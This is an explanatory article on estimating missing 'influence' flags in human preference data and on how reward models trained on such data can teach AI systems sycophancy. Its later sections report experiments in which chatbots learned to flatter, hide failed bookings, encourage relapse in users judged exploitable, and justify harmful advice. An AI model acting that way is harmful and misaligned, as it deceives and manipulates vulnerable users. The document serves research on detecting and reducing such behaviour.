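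The developer should draw each missing flag at random with its estimated probability, rather than mark every blank as influenced if its probability is above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 30%, every blank where the person chose flattery would count as influenced. Filtering would then give 85%, and a conditioned model could largely predict the choice from the flag. Rubin's method, multiple imputation, repeats the random draw several times, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results. The spread between the results indicates how much the missing flags matter.

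Averaging over both values avoids drawing any flags. If π is the chance that a blank would have been a flag, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is

π × P(choice | flagged) + (1 − π) × P(choice | unflagged),

and the loss is minus its logarithm. With π = 0.25, the prediction for A is 65%, which matches the blanks. They therefore agree with what the model learned from the recorded flags and don't distort it. The developer should average only in training, not when scoring.

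One way to minimise such a loss is the expectation–maximization algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing values and fitting the model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, used it to train language models when nobody had recorded which type each annotator belonged to. Their method starts with one model per type and repeats two steps:

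1. For each annotator, compute the probability of belonging to each type, given how well each model predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Train each model on everyone's comparisons, weighted by those probabilities.

Known influence flags would determine most of these weights, so the algorithm would need to estimate only the rest. The method assumes that every type is equally likely to see any given prompt. Like overlap, this assumption often fails when people write their own prompts.

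Prediction and averaging do worse than dropping the blanks when influenced people skip the question. Both apply the pattern among people who answered to people who did not, so they assume that 16% of the blanks would have been flags, when the true figure is 33%. The developer can correct this by auditing the blanks directly. If an audit found that influenced people made about 46% of the comparisons with blanks and 6% of the unflagged ones, the developer could treat a blank as another kind of imperfect flag. Applying the correction for known error rates to A's share of the unflagged comparisons (77.0%) and of the blanks (56.9%) then gives the correct shares, 80% for sober people and 30% for influenced people.

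### When there are no flags at all

If nobody recorded any flags, influence is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's examples include who the annotator is, what day it is, and which of several instructions the annotator was following. In one scenario, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the reward model learns to score that information low, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it.

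Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training on such mixed data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose a response over another one drawn from the dataset. For a single pair, this is the 65% from the worked example. With more responses, the ranking can differ from a ranking by people's average scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average scores from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The sober preference is no easier to recover, because it requires one group's scores rather than everyone's average.

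*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO and showed that the ranking of responses depends on how the developer sampled them, because a response's Borda count depends on which other responses it competes against. In one example, half the people give three responses scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response beats the first in 50.2% of direct comparisons, but the first beats the third in 57.5% of comparisons and the second beats the third in only 52.0%. Raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% therefore moves the first response to the top.

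If those two groups were sober and influenced people, a few extra mediocre responses could decide whether candour or flattery ranked first, though nobody's preferences had changed. Collecting more data would not help. As in voting, there is also a risk of manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, notes that contributors who understand the rule can shape the outcome through the labels and comparisons they provide. *The Sign Estimator* proposes an alternative to standard training, which it finds can give weak preferences too much weight and strong ones too little. Its method may summarise the whole population more fairly, but the summary would still include the influenced people.

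### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they called distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. Suppose a response wins about 60% of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike. A single score can't explain this, but a wide range of scores can, because some people would love the response and others would hate it.

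They summarised a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each response's range).

An r² near 1 means the text of the responses explains nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower r² means more of the variation comes from hidden context. In a test on the 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the model was not told which objective each annotator had. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together.

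The drop is clear, but no fixed r² threshold indicates hidden context. When the researchers used a different family of distributions, r² was 0.53 on the harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.41 on both sets of comparisons together. A developer would therefore need a similar dataset from sober people for comparison. The test was also easy, since half the comparisons followed one objective and half the other. Influence that affects one comparison in a thousand would barely change r². A low r² also would not reveal whether the hidden context was drink, taste or a confusing instruction.

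The ranges can also make scoring more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both objectives preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. One version of their method reduced this to 13.4% by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This works because a harmful answer is good by one objective and very bad by the other. It would not reliably help with flattery, because influenced people also dislike candour, so flattering and candid responses would both have wide ranges.

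Later work has examined what extra data would reveal more. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split between two responses. Perhaps everyone is undecided and answers at random, perhaps half the people firmly prefer each response, or perhaps everyone thinks the responses are equally good and the tool forces them to pick one. Anonymous choices look identical in all three cases. Offering a "no preference" button identifies people with no preference. Asking the same person twice identifies lasting disagreement, through a simple relation:

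disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ/2,

where τ measures how much people's lasting preferences differ.

Suppose that in the worked example each sober person has an 80% chance of choosing A every time, and each influenced person has a 30% chance. Two random people would disagree 45.5% of the time, and one person asked twice in the same state would give different answers 35% of the time. If everybody had a 65% chance of choosing A, both figures would be 45.5%. Asking people twice could therefore show that the dataset contains different kinds of people, but not that they differ because of influence, since a dataset of sober people with firm but differing tastes would also have a gap. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data.

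Another option is to let people choose among three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple example of why two are not enough. If half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every pair of responses splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. The data determine the mix of preferences if each person makes one choice among three responses and the responses are varied enough. This result assumes that each person scores a response by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Even then, the developer would know only that two groups exist, not which one is sober.

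### Inferring the context from several choices

A reward model can also infer the hidden context from a person's comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called VPL. An encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, which in effect replaces the missing flag. The reward model then scores a response using both its text and a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training makes the person's choices as probable as possible while penalising distributions that stray far from a standard normal distribution.

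The researchers tested VPL on UltraFeedback with synthetic users, some of whom always chose the more helpful response and others the more honest one. They removed the comparisons on which the two groups agreed. An ordinary reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, while VPL was right 74.8% of the time. With four kinds of users, the ordinary model was right 53.5% of the time and VPL 61.5%. VPL still beat the alternatives when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers the encoder read. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and VPL performed like the ordinary model.

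But VPL can fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes produces the same summary for everyone, and the reward model learns to ignore it. On the version with four kinds of users, this happened with both Llama 3 models and all three penalty strengths they tested. VPL's accuracy was then about 57%, the same as an ordinary reward model's. They think a powerful reward model can predict choices well enough from the text alone, so it gains little from using a noisy summary of the person.

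As a remedy, they invent an opposite for each annotator, with every choice reversed, and train the encoder to give the pair mirror-image summaries. It can't do this if it gives everyone the same summary. With this and two changes to the architecture, accuracy rose to about 62%. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, adopts the same remedy and describes the collapse as "a known limitation of VPL".

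Influence is harder to infer than the traits in these experiments. A synthetic user who values honesty always does so, but a person may be drunk in one session and sober in the next. The developer would therefore have to give the encoder comparisons from a single session, and flattery may affect only one of them. The limit on detecting reversals implies that a single choice provides little evidence of whether influence reversed it.

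The inferred context z is also unlabeled, so if it separates people into two clusters, nothing in the data shows which cluster is sober. Choosing the larger one fails on topics where most people are influenced. A small set of comparisons known to be sober could identify the sober cluster. In its language experiments, VPL needs only two to eight answers to adapt to a new user, so a developer could give it some sober answers and use the resulting z for all scoring.

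The same set could help a developer choose between complete reward models. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn several reward models, each of which fits a different group of compatible choices. They point out that distributional preference learning, which gives each response its own range of scores, doesn't track whether the same people love two different responses. Their method starts with many random candidates and goes through the comparisons in random order, eliminating candidates that get each one wrong. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, they skip it. They repeat this with new orders and small random changes to the survivors. The developer could then keep the reward model that best predicts the known sober choices. Nobody appears to have tried this, or VPL, with influence.

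### When the text gives the person away

A reward model may learn about people's states even if it never receives a flag, because the prompts and choices can contain clues. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with a second dataset of rated conversations. They measured how much better the model predicted each choice when that comparison was in its training data than when it was not. A large difference meant that the model had memorised the choice instead of inferring it from general patterns. They then looked for features that predicted memorisation.

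User features predicted memorisation only modestly in PRISM. They were among the strongest predictors in the second dataset, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They did not differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised people's education level through their prompts and preferences.

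These are associations, and the experiment held out each comparison in only five of the 25 runs. The group's choices may also have been harder to predict for some other reason. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that leaving out a flag keeps the person's state out of the scores. People who are drunk or distressed may make more typing errors or write in a more confessional tone. If they usually choose flattery, the model can learn to score flattery higher whenever a prompt reads that way.

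These clues help a classifier predict missing flags, but they also weaken conditioning, because setting the flag to "not influenced" doesn't remove them from the prompt. The model again needs overlap to separate writing style from influence. A developer can test whether it has done so by rewriting prompts in a calm, tidy style without changing the requests. If the gap between the scores of the candid and flattering responses changes, the reward model is probably responding to the writer's apparent state.

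## What happens when an AI system is trained on the resulting rewards

When a developer trains an AI system on a reward model's scores, the system learns to write more of the kinds of responses that score highest. That includes responses that score well only because people chose them after being influenced and nobody flagged those choices. Training on a reward model that is accurate on its dataset can therefore still teach a system to influence people.

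### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Suppose people show an AI system their work, and 90% of its answers are candid. The reward model scores each of these 1. Another 9% are openly flattering and score 0, because the flags caught that kind of flattery. The last 1% are subtly flattering and score 5, because the flags missed it. If a developer draws one candid and one flattering answer at random, the reward model scores the candid one higher 90% of the time. Flattering answers also have a lower average score, 0.5 compared with 1 for candid answers.

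Training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), so it has more effect when the penalty strength λ is small.

| λ | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

Light training makes flattery slightly rarer, so an early check would look reassuring. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, for a given prompt, training makes one kind of response more common exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher for that kind than for the rest. A few very high scores can dominate this average.

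Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, saw a mild version of this with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. When the researchers did train the chatbot directly for hearts, the most heavily trained version received 28% more of them but also began ending conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and their share of the chatbot's responses rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

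Averages over a whole dataset can also hide the topics where influence matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people prefer the response that agrees more with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on pairs of responses, the more agreeable response won 28.4% of the time and lost 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points; the rest were ties. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in another dataset, from a project designed to study differing values, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning the more agreeable response lost slightly more often than it won.

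### When the trained system supplies the next dataset

Developers often respond to such errors by collecting new comparisons from the trained system, so that the reward model learns about the responses that exploited it. In simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the system exploited errors in the rewards less over four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining, although some exploitation remained. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

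However, that experiment used a larger reward model as the annotator, and its preferences stayed the same whatever the system wrote. Flattery changes a human annotator's answer, so new comparisons can repeat the old error.

Suppose the flag in the worked example catches all open flattery (180 comparisons) and misses all subtle flattery (120). The developer filters out the flagged comparisons, trains a system and collects 1,000 new comparisons from it. The new system flatters openly a third as often and subtly twice as often. Influenced people make 60 + 240 = 300 comparisons, the same as before, but the flag's recall falls from 60% to 20%. Filtering the new data gives 66.2%, compared with 72% in the first round and 65% for ignoring the flags.

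The developer would probably see this as progress, because flagged comparisons fall from 250 to 130. Anyone who still assumed a recall of 60% would calculate that influence had dropped from 30% of comparisons to 6%. An audit of the flag is therefore valid only for the system that produced the audited responses.

Users may also change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust in the models. Users who trust a flattering system may return to it more often, and their approval can then become training data.

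OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. Several things changed at once, so the case does not show how much the ratings contributed.

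### Training on feedback from exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, provided an early controlled demonstration. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
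2. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

They ran this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
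| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

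Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had shown little of it in most settings. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Each conversation began with notes about the user, and the notes on exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately.

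In one example, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a chatbot trained with 10% exploitable users whether to take some to stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but warned him against relapsing when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The chatbot also learned to target exploitable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a version where half the users were exploitable, it learned to do this even faster when the only clue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

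### Filtering the harmful conversations

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. One variant gave it a general instruction to look for harm, and another gave it a set of written principles. A third had it rate harm on a five-point scale and removed any conversation rated above 2. The last variant kept the harmful conversations as thumbs-down examples.

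These filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this, although its input included the failed attempt and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

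The filter was applied to the chatbot's behaviour, whereas an influence flag describes the user's state. A flag might have worked better in the therapy setting, where the exploitable users were a distinct group. It would probably have been useless for bookings, because those users were in a fit state to judge but couldn't see the error. The experiment also used the ratings directly for training, without a separate reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the harm a reward model trained on filtered comparisons would pass on. Because the users were simulated and the booking tool always failed, the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

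### Later experiments

In the closest later experiment, the chatbot could not tell which users were exploitable, and it changed its behaviour towards everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a chatbot to comfort simulated users, with each user's final emotional state as the reward. The researchers varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%. They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, using the site's verdict on whether each writer was at fault.

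For every 10-point increase in that share, the rate at which the chatbot cleared at-fault writers of blame rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Asking for honesty gave little protection, as the increase was 11 points for at-fault writers who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. The chatbot distinguished writers who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it was more likely to reassure both groups.

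When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot mostly targeted users, as in the earlier study. It told at least 96% of the users who wanted reassurance that they were not at fault, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals.

When training included no validation-seeking users, the chatbot stayed at its original level. This supports filtering, since a perfect flag would remove those users. A flag as good as the worked example's would cut their share from the default of 24.6% to about 13%, which should prevent roughly half of the increase. But these users had a lasting wish for reassurance, and a flag for a temporary state such as drunkenness might miss them.

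Other experiments have found similar effects when the reward is success with an audience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials, with a simulated juror's change of belief as the reward. Manipulative tactics per trial rose by more than 25%, and invented claims more than quadrupled. Penalising these tactics in the reward cut them by more than half, although coercion fell more than distortion of the facts. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them much better at spotting it, but hardly changed how often they used manipulative tactics. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training for engagement on simulated social media raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even when the models were told to be truthful.

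### Down-weighting

A loss weight reduces the reward for influence, but training can magnify whatever remains. In the earlier bereavement example, where distressed people made nearly all the comparisons, a reward model trained without the weight would predict that people choose response A 32.5% of the time. A loss weight of 1/2 on flagged comparisons raises this only to 34.8%, so response B still scores higher. If the AI system starts by giving each response half the time and λ is 0.25, training leaves it giving A 5% of the time without the loss weight and 7% with it. A would score higher than B only if the weight were below about 0.08.

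A reliability weight can reverse the order of the scores, which is dangerous if the weight is wrong. Suppose sober and influenced people both choose a civil answer over an insulting one 90% of the time, every such comparison is flagged, and the developer sets the weight to 1/6. The reward model would then treat most of the choices as the reverse of what people prefer. The closest its prediction can get to the recorded 90% is 83%, which it approaches by scoring the insulting answer further and further above the civil one. An AI system trained on these scores would learn to insult people.

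### Conditioning

A conditioned reward model learns what people prefer when they are influenced, and in the worked example it scores flattery above candour when the flag is "influenced". If the developer set the flag from each user's actual state, training would teach the AI system to be candid with sober people and to flatter drunk or grieving ones. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had to discover which users to target, whereas this reward would identify them.

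Giving a system information about its users can have a similar effect even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages containing doubtful claims. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Setting the flag from the user's state also creates a problem in longer conversations. If the "influenced" flag adds a fixed amount b to every score, b cancels out of the comparisons, so training may leave it at any value. This is harmless if the flag stays the same throughout a conversation. But if the flag can change, the AI system gains b whenever it moves the user into the influenced state, so a positive b would reward it for influencing people.

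Fixing the flag at "not influenced" solves both problems, because the reward model then scores every response by the same standard, and changing the user's state earns no reward by itself. The AI system can still take the user's condition into account. If someone mentions a bereavement, the reward model can score a gentle answer higher, provided that uninfluenced people would choose one for a grieving person.

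This protection is limited because the scores still contain any influence that the flags missed, and the reward model may infer the user's state from the prompt. The favourite-colour experiment suggests that an AI system could learn to exploit even an indirect clue. Where the data lack overlap, some kinds of response may have appeared only in flagged comparisons. Their scores under "not influenced" are then unreliable estimates, and training will favour responses whose estimates are too high.

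Storing influenced people's preferences in a conditioned reward model is risky because anyone with access to the model could set the flag to "influenced" and train a system to please people who are drunk or easily flattered. A filtered reward model has no flag to set. If the conditioned model has separate heads, the developer can delete the one for influenced people before training the AI system. The developer can also train a new reward model to copy the "not influenced" scores and discard the original.

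### Checks before and after training

Before training an AI system, a developer can score matched responses with and without manipulative content. For example, one response could criticise an essay, and the other could make the same criticisms but add that only a brilliant writer could have produced it. If such additions tend to raise the score when the flag is set to "not influenced", influence has probably affected the rewards.

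Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses from an ordinary chatbot, drawing more responses made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses, as Sharma and colleagues did with up to 32, is therefore a way to preview the effects of training with less computation.

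Comparing average scores would miss the subtle flattery in this section's first example, so the developer should also compare the averages of e^(r/λ) at the λ they plan to use. With λ = 1, these are 15.7 for flattering answers and 2.7 for candid ones. Detecting rare types of manipulation requires large samples. If a type makes up 1% of flattering responses, a sample of 64 has about an even chance of containing none of it.

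If a reward model fails the check, the developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every flattering response. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such responses more common:

λ × log(average e^(r/λ) for flattering responses / average e^(r/λ) for the others).

In the example this is 1.76 with λ = 1 and 2.85 with λ = 0.5. The penalty works only if a detector recognises the flattery, so it won't help with subtle flattery that both the flag and the detector miss. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

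Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to harm after training. The harmful chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots stayed within about 4 points of the original model on a common sycophancy test, but their reassurance of writers who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points.

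More useful tests separate cases where agreement is right from cases where it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Reddit verdicts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages with notes on whether each claim was valid. A developer should also send the same request with different details about the user, including details that seem irrelevant, because targeting can't be detected when every test user looks alike. The system's written reasoning may not reveal the targeting either. Williams and colleagues' chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

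People who took no part in the conversations can compare the new system's responses with the old system's, including responses that no flag or filter caught. If the reward keeps rising while these people increasingly prefer the old responses, the new system has probably learned a kind of influence that the flags miss.
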